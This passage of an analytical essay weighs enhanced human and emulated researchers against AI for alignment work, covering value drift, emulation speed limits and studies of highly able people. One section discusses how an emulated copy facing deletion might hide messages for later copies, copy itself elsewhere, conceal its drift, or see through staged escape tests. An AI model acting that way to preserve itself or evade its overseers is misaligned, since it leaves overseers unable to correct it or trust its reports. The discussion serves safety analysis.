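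Carlsmith says that to the extent enhanced people could take over as easily as advanced AI could, we shouldn't assume they are safe. A biologically enhanced person has one body, needs sleep and can't make copies, so would have far fewer ways to take over than an AI or an emulation. This makes the objection weaker against a modestly enhanced scientist who works under supervision. But that scientist would be designing a superintelligence, and anyone who secretly controlled it could use it to take over in any way it could.

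Humans are also bad at accepting correction. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change its goals. People usually resist the human equivalents, death and brainwashing. Carlsmith says that humans may be reasonably nice by default but are not especially corrigible. If an AI behaves badly in testing, its developer can retrain or delete it. Nobody may do that to a researcher, and even a drug with reversible effects would wear off only if the researcher agreed to stop taking it. Independence can be good, since a researcher with a conscience can refuse to build a weapon for a dictator. Carlsmith also points out that people who resist shutdown are not trying to kill everyone. Still, a programme that relied on human researchers could not correct them at will.

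Carlsmith's remaining objection is that people shape an AI's motives much more deliberately than a person's. Developers choose what an AI learns from, reward some answers over others, and can test it in thousands of invented situations, while nobody could ethically raise a child that way. He was writing about emulation, and said that giving an AI good motives may be easier than creating an emulation that has them, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be.

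Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce a complicated mix of strange drives, and Carlsmith finds this quite plausible. He accepts that such drives would make it harder for people to predict an AI's behaviour in new situations, but argues that an AI could still follow instructions safely without human-like motives. When he published that reply, Carlsmith was about to start work at Anthropic, an AI company, and he said that he spoke only for himself.

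### Telling growth from drift

All this assumes that enhanced researchers keep the motives they began with. They might not, and it can be hard to tell whether someone's values have improved or merely changed.

An imaginary researcher, Anna, cares about people alive today and those who may live later. Over five years of enhancement treatment, she becomes far better at mathematics. By the end, she cares about present people only as a means to a good future, and says she has outgrown a prejudice.

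The younger Anna would have been appalled to hear of this change, so by her standards it is drift. But this test can also count real improvement as drift. Someone brought up to think foreigners matter less might be dismayed to learn that they will one day give half their income to strangers abroad, perhaps only because they haven't yet heard the reasons for it.

The older Anna approves of the change, but her approval proves little because she judges her new values by those same values. If the treatment had made her care only about chess, she would approve of that too. Others could learn more from disapproval, since a person who says "I have become colder, and I don't like it" has probably kept enough of the old values to notice the loss.

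A third test is whether Anna approves of how the change came about. Before treatment she could write down which influences she would accept, such as new facts, or long arguments with people free to disagree. The three tests give these results for three possible causes of the same change:

| Cause of Anna's change | Does the earlier Anna approve of the result? | Does the later Anna approve of the result? | Is the cause one she agreed to accept? |
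|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of open argument with able critics | No | Yes | Yes |
| A side effect that dulled her sympathy | No | Yes | No |
| Colleagues who admired ruthlessness | No | Yes | No |

The test of the process is the most useful because only it can distinguish a change in values caused by open argument from one caused by the side effect or the ruthless colleagues. It is also the hardest to carry out, because several causes may act at once, and a treatment that dulls sympathy may make a cold argument sound more convincing. Anna might sincerely report that the argument persuaded her when the drug was the main cause. Researchers could compare her with people who heard the same arguments without the treatment, and experiments on adult brains can show whether some interventions alter moral judgements directly.

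People also disagree about what a good process is. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* discusses how people might think about their values without having to compete for power at the same time. One commenter on it asks whether people deliberate as well as they do only because of competition. Europeans developed many of today's habits of reasoning during the Enlightenment, and other societies often adopted them because they had been conquered or wanted to avoid conquest. If the commenter is right, a calm and sheltered institute might be a worse place for Anna to examine her values than it looks.

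Slow enhancement makes each change easier to study, but it can also hide a gradual drift in values. For example, Anna might have to decide whether to launch a superintelligence early. An early launch would raise the chance of a future with a trillion people by one percentage point, an expected gain of 10 billion lives, but it would kill 800 million people alive today. If she counts each present person as equal to 15 future people, the deaths weigh as much as 12 billion future lives, so she waits. Two rounds of treatment then lower her weighting of present people from 15 to 13.5 and then to 12.15. The deaths now weigh as much as 9.7 billion future lives, so she launches. Each change was small enough for the previous Anna to overlook. To catch such drift, assessors would have to compare her with the person she was before the first treatment, rather than before the latest one.

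### Whether there are right values to find

How bad Anna's change is depends partly on whether moral realism is true. Philosophers have long disputed this view, which holds that some values are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is true, cleverer people might discover moral truths as better mathematicians discover theorems, and forcing Anna back to her old values could be a mistake. But even if realism is true, intelligence may not help people find moral truths, and people may not act on the ones they find. MIRI's founders once assumed something like this link between intelligence and good values, but later abandoned the assumption.

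Philosophers are unlikely to settle soon whether moral realism is true. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. A sensible enhancement programme would therefore have to be safe whether or not moral realism is true.

Another possibility is that no values are correct for everyone, but each person has values they would settle on after enough reflection, regardless of the order in which they met the arguments. Anna's coldness might then be a stage she would eventually leave. It would do little lasting harm as long as she made no irreversible decision in the meantime, which is a good reason to keep her away from the launch of a superintelligence. Other researchers might settle on different values, so it would still matter whom the programme chose.

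Soares went further, according to a participant in the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*. He reportedly said that it shouldn't matter who does the job, because people should reach much the same good outcome by any path, and that the job wouldn't involve making anyone dictator for life. Another participant had called this "literally false". The defence was that people's selfish wishes are mostly about their own lives, and that the universe is big enough for people with different wishes to live differently. That works for someone who wants a palace, but not for someone who wants to decide how everybody else lives or who thinks a neighbour's way of life is evil.

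The same person might also end up with quite different values depending on which book, friend or treatment came first. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's and Soares's own arguments about AI to make this case about humans. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down, but doesn't correct strange values. Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy collections of makeshift parts, with goals that depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds look like that too. He calls the idea that most people would converge on the same values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

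He gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible after subtracting the suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups have a lot in common, and both would give a patient painkillers. But if they controlled the whole universe, classical utilitarians would try to fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty. People who agree about everyday cases can disagree completely about extreme ones, which the builders of a superintelligence may face.

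Carlsmith made a related point in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) about the common view that what someone really values is whatever they would want if they were wiser and better informed. There are many ways to imagine a wiser version of a person, these versions may disagree, and there may be no further fact about which one shows what the person really values. Even so, in the later essay he expects that a great many humans would create a far better future than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

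Dai is more pessimistic about ordinary reflection. Dai thinks morality is largely a status game in which people adopt the views that will win them respect, and that they avoid admitting this because doing so would lower their status. Dai also thinks the vast majority of people lack both the "hardware" (raw mental capacity) and the "software" (a sound philosophical tradition) to reflect well on their values. This is partly an argument for enhancement, which could supply the hardware. But enhancement would not supply the tradition, and a clever person can play a status game very well. A closed group of enhanced researchers who competed to seem the most rational might talk one another into a view like Anna's.

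If the path does matter, enhanced humans still have the advantage of starting with human ways of thinking about values. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that developers will need to build AIs that reason about philosophy as humans do. Enhanced people would start out reasoning this way, though nobody knows how much a large enhancement would change how they reason.

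In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which takes people far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that a way of life can be valuable for one kind of being and not for another, so radically enhanced people might be right to value their new lives even though ordinary people are right not to want to become like them. Raising an average person's IQ to 145 would be moderate by this standard, since some people already have one that high. Making a leading scientist smarter than Einstein would be closer to what Agar rejects.

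### The power of a small enhanced group

Value drift would do much less damage if enhanced researchers only gave advice. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI needs almost perfect values if it will run the whole future without correction, but its values can have considerable flaws if it follows instructions safely. Likewise, a team needs less trust if others must approve its design than if it decides a superintelligence's goals itself. The difference shrinks if nobody outside the team can understand the design.

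Yudkowsky and Soares say it is entirely reasonable to worry that such a team might seize power. They also expect a principal–agent problem, which can arise when one person acts for another, knows more about the work, and wants something different. For example, a builder may recommend repairs that a house doesn't need. The problem would matter far more with people building a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it easier to solve than aligning an AI with inhuman drives.

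The team might not even think it was doing wrong. Agar warned in a 2013 article that enhancement could create beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, and that ordinary people would then lose out whenever the two groups' interests conflicted. Humans already treat animals this way, mostly without malice. The danger would arise even if enhanced people only believed they had a higher status.

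One response to the risk of value drift is to make enhancement widely available, so that enhanced outsiders could check the team's work and no single group's drift would decide the future. But then nobody would select the kindest candidates, and some enhanced people would go into capabilities research.

Enhancing people in slow steps would give everyone else time to adapt, and to stop the programme if the first few researchers changed for the worse. Stopping it would require somebody with both the power and the will to do so. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* accepts mild enhancement but warns that competition could push enhanced people to become less and less human, and that some steps would be irreversible. It criticises MIRI for having this fear about AI but not about the humans who might come after us. If two countries ran rival programmes, each might hesitate to remove its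 most productive researchers just because they had grown colder. An international agreement to pause AI would reduce that pressure only if it covered enhancement programmes too.

Good institutions are therefore essential to the plan, especially if Carlsmith is right that people are safe mainly because others limit them. The researchers who design a superintelligence could be excluded from deciding whether to launch it. Separate teams, with members from different countries and traditions, could look for faults in one another's designs, and ordinary officials could hold a veto. These arrangements would probably work better on people than on AI systems, since enhanced people would still have families, reputations and a fear of prison. But the arrangements would fail if the team launched a superintelligence that obeyed only its makers, because no court could then enforce a judgment against those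 makers.

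## Running emulated researchers faster and in many copies

An emulated researcher, if anyone could build one, might run far faster than a human and in many copies. At a thousandfold speed-up, it would experience a thousand years of subjective time in one calendar year. Emulated researchers would therefore have far more time to solve alignment, but their values would also have far more time to change. An enhanced adult would live at the same pace as everyone else, among people who could notice if their values changed.

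### The case for emulating people first

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made the case for emulation while working at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Salamon presented it on 4 August 2011 at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human thinking (AGI-11, *Schedule*, 2011). MIRI (2014) later released a transcript and credited the work to both of them.

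In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon notes that an emulation would copy a particular person, with familiar human motives. A project could therefore choose suitable people and design its rules in advance. She does not think this makes emulations safe. She says only that "maybe" they would care about the rest of us, and illustrates the drawbacks of human values with a picture of marching soldiers.

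A project could also test an emulated person far more thoroughly than an employer can test a job candidate. It could start the same saved copy a hundred times, put it in a different situation each time, and give it a job only after seeing how it behaved. Unlike a living candidate, the copy would not remember the earlier tests. Salamon compared this testing to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and accepted that moral objections might rule it out.

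Speed matters most if countries or companies are racing to build AGI, because the leader may skimp on safety to stay ahead. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulations a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety, or 400 at a hundredfold speed-up. But the leader could lose this advantage if a rival stole even one copy, because the rival would gain a trained researcher and everything that researcher knew.

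Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones, so the period would end either with AGI or with a halt to research. She thought emulation probably improved humanity's chances, but was least sure whether anyone could make it arrive before other kinds of advanced AI.

### What speed cannot shorten

A faster mind still has to wait for the outside world. Suppose that a fraction *w* of a project's normal duration has to pass at the world's own pace, and that emulation makes the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then goes

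1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. If waiting makes up a tenth of the project, a thousandfold speed-up in thinking makes the whole project only 9.9 times faster. A four-year lead is then worth about 40 years of ordinary research instead of 4,000. Even if waiting makes up only one part in a thousand, the project gets just half of the nominal speed-up.

An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience a month-long training run as 83 years, so it could spend a whole career on a mistaken theory before seeing the result. The project could pause the emulation during the run, but that would give up the extra speed. Laws, treaties and votes would also take as long as they do now. Conceptual work would gain the most from the speedup, but mistakes there are hardest to notice.

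Salamon saw an advantage in computers seeming slow to emulations. If an experimental AI ran for an hour, the emulations watching it would have about 42 subjective days to study it. In the talk's abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that emulations would have plenty of thinking time for each unit of computing power, which should lead them to prefer deep theory to "brute force" methods that use a lot of hardware. This would suit alignment if the problem can be solved through theory, but if it needs many experiments, the emulations would spend most of their time waiting for results.

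### Four ways for values to drift

The simplest cause of drift is time. Nobody has lived for 200 years, so nobody knows what that does to a mind. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated workers, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that their minds would grow inflexible and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he put a useful career at perhaps one century, which would make 4,000 subjective years equal to forty consecutive careers. Hanson's *More Than Death, Fear Decay* argues by analogy with old software and old firms, which become harder to change as they adapt, and with human brains, which come to depend more on what they already know. An inflexible researcher might keep the same values for a long time, but would also be slow to give up a bad theory.

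Isolation could make the effect of time worse. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would wait 2.7 years for a reply that someone outside sent the next day. It would have regular company only from other emulations running at the same speed. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly. A team that had lived apart for subjective centuries might find ordinary people's concerns as remote as we find those of medieval monks.

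Emulations might also edit themselves. A researcher who wanted more patience for long proofs could adjust their own software and become less interested in people as a side effect. Salamon warned that brains could quickly become inhuman once people started editing them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most alterations to cause impairment or mental illness, but notes that experimenters could try them on thousands of copies, keep the few that benefited and delete the rest. Hanson thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for more than limited tweaks, which would reduce the danger.

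Competition could change a workforce's values even if no individual's values changed. Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Their owner could save a worker at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. Emulations that wanted to keep living would resist, so they would cost more for the same work. In a free market, people would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of the computers, and workers who insisted on surviving could no longer afford to survive.

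A small advantage is enough for emulations that accept deletion to become the majority. Suppose that they start as 1 per cent of the population and that their numbers double every month relative to the others. After ten months they make up 91 per cent of the population, although nobody has changed their mind about deletion.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) follows the same process further. In one scenario, emulations save money by handing over arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions to specialised modules, until no conscious being is left. In another, they stay conscious, but those that spend time on friendship, humour or art lose out to those that only work. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but uses them to cast doubt on the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good. He argues that if it doesn't, only a single authority able to control evolution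 worldwide could prevent such outcomes.

A single alignment project working during a pause would escape most of this market pressure. But if its managers kept running whichever copies produced the most results, they would select for devotion to work in much the same way.

### How much adults change

Psychologists have tracked how ordinary adults' values change over about a decade. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times between 2008 and 2020. Participants rated how much they cared about things such as helping others, power and security. For each value, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's ratings at different times. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same place in the ranking, and 0 would mean that the earlier ranking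 didn't help predict the later one.

The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Much of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is probably measurement error, since few people overhaul their values in a year but many answer a short questionnaire differently from day to day. If the error was the same in every survey, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives an underlying correlation of roughly 0.8 over about a decade. Leijen and colleagues also measured how stable the order of each person's values was over the 12 years. The average correlation was 0.61, with the youngest generation changing most.

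The direction in which people's values change also matters. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 members of the public over 26 years. Values kept changing until about the age of 40. As people grew older, they cared more about others' welfare, order and tradition, and less about success and power. That is encouraging, but ordinary adults also marry, have children and watch their parents grow old, which a fast-running emulation would not do in the usual way.

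Studies of personality cover longer periods. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier research in which 99 men took the same personality test twice, 30 years apart. The correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across the test's scales. Among Harvard alumni tested at about 22 and again at about 67, the correlations for three traits were only 0.19 to 0.38.

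Harris and colleagues traced Scottish people whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics at about 14. Of the original 1,208 people, 174 rated themselves at age 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple correlations showed no significant stability over the 63 years, although a more complex analysis found some stability in how steady people's moods were. Comparing teachers' ratings with people's ratings of themselves would weaken any correlation. Much of the change may also have come before adulthood, so a researcher scanned at 45 would probably change less.

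Personality correlations may also stop falling after a while. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) discusses correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 over 20 years, and suggests that stable influences such as genes may keep part of a personality from ever changing. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) built a statistical model that separates stability from change. The model attributed about 70 per cent of the reliable differences between people to the stable part, according to *Open SOEP* (2019).

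### From decades to centuries

A simpler formula shows what these findings could mean for an emulation. Let *c* be the part of people's differences that never changes, and *a* the correlation that remains in the changeable part after each decade. After *t* decades, the expected correlation with the starting values is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The table's figures for *a* (0.7) and *c* are illustrative. The figure for *a* was not measured from anyone's values, but it is close to the ten-year correlation of 0.65 that *Personality over Time* (2021) estimates from early studies of personality.

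| Subjective time | Calendar time at a thousandfold speed-up | Correlation if *c* = 0 | Correlation if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.65 days | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50 years | 18 days | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 years | 36.5 days | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.50 |

After a century of subjective time, or little more than five weeks of real time, an emulation's starting values might be almost useless for predicting its current ones, or they might still be a moderately good guide. Which it is depends almost entirely on *c*, which nobody can measure over a century because no adult has been studied for that long. The stable part might also be smaller in an emulation if a body, a family and a home town help keep people stable, because the emulation would have lost all three.

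A correlation doesn't measure whether values are good. Suppose five researchers score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for concern about strangers, and a century later each scores five points lower. The correlation between their earlier and later scores is 1, because every score fell by the same amount, yet all five now care much less about strangers. If they had all come to care more, but by different amounts, the correlation could have been lower. The formula therefore shows how quickly people might lose the ability to predict an emulation's values from the original person's, but not whether those values would get worse.

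### Resets and short runs

The obvious remedy is to restart the researcher from a saved copy before the drift goes far. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes. Shulman suggests testing the saved version with psychological tests and staged temptations, inspecting its software, and then running copies only for a limited time. Shulman (2012) says in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. A reset would return each copy to the standard the saved version had met.

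It would also erase everything the copy had learned. The next copy could read its predecessor's notes, but reading takes time. Suppose each run lasts 100 subjective days and leaves notes that take two days to read. The second copy spends two days reading, the third spends four, and the fifty-first spends all 100 and does no new work. By then, nearly fourteen years of running time have produced about seven years of new research. Better summaries would delay this, but a summary leaves out much of what makes someone an expert, such as a feel for which ideas are worth trying.

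Shulman proposes saving a new version once a copy has learned what it needs, and starting later copies from that version. The new version would keep the knowledge, but also any change in values that came with it. As with an enhanced person, the project would have to compare each new version with the original and decide which changes to accept. Notes left for later copies can also pass on changes in values, because a bad argument that persuaded one copy to care less about people alive today may well persuade the next.

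Spreading the work over many copies also limits drift, because each copy runs for less subjective time. Hanson estimates that the cost of the computer rises roughly in proportion to an emulation's speed. Running 1,000 copies at human speed for a year would therefore cost about as much as running one copy a thousand times faster, and both would give 1,000 subjective years of thought.

| | 1,000 copies for one subjective year | One copy for 1,000 subjective years |
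|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation with starting values, *c* = 0 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Expected correlation with starting values, *c* = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Ideas the team could try for a year each | 1,000, all at once | 1,000, one after another |
| Longest chain of year-long steps one mind could follow | 1 step | 1,000 steps |

The thousand copies would do well at tasks that people can divide up, such as looking for faults in a thousand designs, but badly at developing a theory in which each step takes a year and depends on understanding the previous one. Nobody knows how to merge the memories of many copies into one mind, so the copies would have to pass on their results in writing. The single copy could finish the theory if its mind lasted, but on Hanson's estimate it would wear out long before then. A hundred copies working for ten years each would be a compromise, with an expected correlation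 of 0.70 or 0.85.

### Checks by other copies and by the original

Copies could watch one another for signs of drift, but copies of one person share that person's blind spots. The ten reviewers in the earlier example caught nearly every wrong proposal only because their mistakes were independent. Ten identical copies in the same state would catch only the wrong proposals that a single copy would catch. They might also all be convinced by the same argument for seizing power. Copies could notice drift in each other if they had drifted in different directions, but those who had spent a century in the same isolated team might all have drifted the same way.

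Copies of different people would make better inspectors than copies of one person. Shulman imagines rival countries enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams that include copies of people each country trusts. Every inspector could warn the outside world, messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and the inspectors would regularly be returned to a saved state. An alignment project could use the same arrangement. It could also periodically start an untouched copy of each researcher, show it what the researcher now believed, and ask whether it was alarmed.

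The person whose brain was scanned could make the same check if they were still alive, but Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. Even if the original survived, the emulation's speed would make frequent checks difficult. At a thousandfold speed-up, weekly meetings would be 19 subjective years apart for the emulation. The two could instead meet for an hour after every subjective month, with the emulation slowed to human speed for the conversation. If the original could manage 40 meetings a week, the emulation could live through only 40 months a week, which is about 170 times human speed instead of a thousand. The original would still have to judge arguments that had taken a month to develop.

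### What the work would do to the copies

If emulations are conscious, these safety measures could seriously harm them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this with Emma, an imaginary emulation built from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers trick her into thinking she has escaped to see what she will do, and they erase her memory and adjust her mind when they dislike her choices. They also return her to earlier, more productive states and create short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which such treatment may wrong her, including deception, brainwashing and destruction. They conclude that people should delay creating such beings until they have resolved these problems, though they do not think ethical alignment is impossible.

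Shulman and Salamon propose several of the same practices as ways to make emulations trustworthy. A project that dropped these practices on moral grounds would lose some of its protection against drift.

People disagree about how bad deletion would be. Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy as something they had chosen not to remember. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, quotes him calling the deletion of a copy a few hours old "a rather small loss". Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies. But the survey did not ask about a copy that dies while another copy lives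 on. Losing an hour of memories is also very different from losing a year in which the copy has made friends and discoveries of its own.

The project could try to recruit people who would agree to all this. But a copy that remembers agreeing might still want to live once its own deletion was an hour away. The people least troubled by deletion may also be a poor choice for designing a superintelligence. Shulman describes a war in which the attacker would destroy its enemy but lose 90 per cent of its own population. A superorganism might accept losses that would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, because it could replace its dead with copies. Researchers who had come to see their own lives as replaceable might see other people's lives the same way.

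Emulated workers would not necessarily be unhappy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers against assuming that an emulation would feel as they would if they had to work constantly and never saw their families. An emulation of someone who loved mathematics might enjoy waking up rested, again and again, to a new problem. But a copy that was content at the start of a run would still have reasons to resist the run's end.

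A copy facing deletion would have little to lose by disobeying, because its makers could hardly threaten it with anything worse. It could hide a message to later copies in its notes, or try to send itself to another computer. Resets would also discourage honesty. If an emulation admitted that it was growing colder, its makers would get a useful warning but might respond by erasing it, so an emulation that wanted to survive would learn not to tell them.

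Staged tests could fail for a similar reason. Anyone who volunteered for scanning would probably know about such tests and suspect that any chance to escape was staged. Hanson expects such suspicions to make emulations especially loyal in unusual situations. That would help the makers as long as the emulations stayed suspicious, but the makers could learn little from a good test result about how the emulations would act when they were sure that a chance was real.

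Better treatment would give the copies more reason to cooperate. Hanson notes that retirement at a slow speed would be very cheap. If cost is proportional to speed, the computer that runs one researcher at a thousandfold speed-up could instead support a whole team of 1,000 retired copies at human speed. That computer could not support everyone if the project started a new copy for each hour of work, since 1,000 subjective years would produce nearly 9 million copies. The project could store those copies without running them, but the copies would have to trust people to wake them one day. The project could also give researchers the right to refuse a reset, which might make them more open about changes they notice in themselves. But a researcher whose values had drifted could use the same right to keep the new values.

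## Studies of people with very high ability

Psychologists have followed thousands of very able children into middle age and counted their doctorates, papers and patents. Other researchers have tested whether more intelligent people judge evidence more fairly, predict events more accurately or treat others better. People born with high ability may differ from people who gain it through a treatment, but no closer comparison exists.

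### Differences within the top 1 per cent

In 1972 the psychologist Julian Stanley gave 450 bright 12- to 14-year-olds from Baltimore the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admission test for students about four years older. Many scored well above the admission cut-offs of elite universities. His project became the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which had tracked some 5,000 people by 2016, when Clynes described its results in *How to raise a genius*.

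Stanley needed a hard test because very able children get nearly everything right on tests meant for their own age, which hides the large differences between them. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct SMPY, estimate in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) that the top 1 per cent cover more than a third of the whole range of ability. They divided over 2,300 participants from the top 1 per cent into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, patents, publications and high incomes than the bottom quarter.

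*Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (2025), an article from RIOT IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, reports that the top quarter was 3.56 times more likely than the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate and 3.01 times more likely to hold a patent. These figures appear to be odds ratios, which exaggerate the gap when they are read as ratios of probabilities and the outcome is common. If 20 per cent of the bottom quarter had doctorates, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.56 gives the top quarter odds of 0.89, which is a 47 per cent chance, or about 2.4 times the bottom quarter's.

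A high SAT score also helps people get into good universities, so the gap might come from better teaching and contacts. But Lubinski and Benbow report similar differences among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing.

Two groups of children scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156 on the normal curve. SMPY found 320 of them, and Duke University identified another 259. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) followed the Duke group to age 40.

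| Outcome | SMPY group | Duke group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one refereed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

Clynes puts the doctorate rate at about 25 times the general population's for the top 1 per cent, and about 50 times for the top 1 in 10,000. The difference in tenure rates is smaller. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2014), Lubinski, Benbow and Kell found that 4.1 per cent of two cohorts from the top 1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, almost the same as in the Duke group, although those cohorts were older and had had more time to earn it. On these figures, greater ability still improves people's chances at the very top, but it does not make success likely, since at least 85 per cent of the most able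 group held no patent.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measured ability by scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students from over 100 countries try to solve six unfamiliar problems worth seven points each. The study traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and recorded who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, what each had published by 2015, and who had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

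The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. After controlling for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher would therefore have about a third more publications and 60 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

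The gap was widest for the rarest achievements. An IMO gold medallist who went on to a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Only about nine of the 4,710 participants won a Fields Medal, so the true multiple could be much higher or lower. If alignment research resembles pure mathematics, the result still fits Benson-Tilsen's view that alignment would gain more from a few extremely able people than from many fairly able ones.

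Agarwal and Gaule point out that IMO problems differ from research problems in mathematics. Contestants know that a solution exists and must find it quickly, without reading earlier work or asking for help. Researchers also have to form new concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. Conceptual alignment research is even less like a contest, because researchers can't yet state the main problem precisely.

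### Thresholds, opportunity and personality

According to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), psychologists including Howard Gardner, Donald MacKinnon and Joseph Renzulli have suggested that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level. Clynes associates the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the writer Malcolm Gladwell with a popular version of this idea, in which practice matters much more than further ability above an IQ of about 120. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews the evidence and finds little support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, the thresholds they reported differed, and larger studies did not find one. Wai has published research on SMPY data, so this review is not fully independent of that project.

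A Swedish study is the best recent evidence on the other side. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 men with their scores on military tests taken as young adults. Scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year ($57,300 by the conversion in Fortune, 2023), but not above that. Linköping University (2023) adds that ability did not explain differences in prestige between occupations such as accountant, judge and professor. However, wages and prestige are poor measures of discovery, since a banker may earn ten times as much as a mathematician without solving harder problems.

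Opportunity matters as well. Among IMO contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries and received 56 per cent fewer citations. The gap in papers is about as large as the one between contestants whose scores differ by 13 points. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of the gap comes from worse universities and how much from contestants choosing better-paid careers. Schooling makes a difference within rich countries too. According to Clynes, SMPY participants who skipped a school grade were 60 per cent more likely to earn a doctorate or patent than equally able children who did not.

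Giving able people an opportunity does not ensure that they use it. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) ran a trial with 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries and randomly assigned some of them to an 18-week course. About half of those assigned barely took part, and little that the researchers knew beforehand predicted which half. They estimate that full participation raised results by 0.66 SD. Likewise, if a programme raised people's IQs, many of them might not want to spend decades on alignment.

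Interests and personality help explain who makes use of their ability. In 1992 SMPY recruited 714 first- and second-year doctoral students from top American science and engineering programmes. Lubinski and Benbow report that those who had become leaders in their fields by age 50 worked longer hours and had narrower interests than the rest. They had also scored higher on scales for self-confidence and dominance, and lower on one for "abasement", which includes a tendency to self-criticism. Such traits may help a scientist win arguments and funding, but they may not suit an alignment researcher, who has to notice when their own design for a superintelligence is unsafe.

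IQ tests can also miss people with exceptional ability. Lewis Terman, who began a famous study of gifted children in 1921, rejected William Shockley because his IQ of 129 was too low. Shockley later shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor. Stanley suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified him. Similarly, choosing candidates or embryos for enhancement by general IQ alone might overlook the particular abilities that the work requires.

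### Knowing when one is wrong

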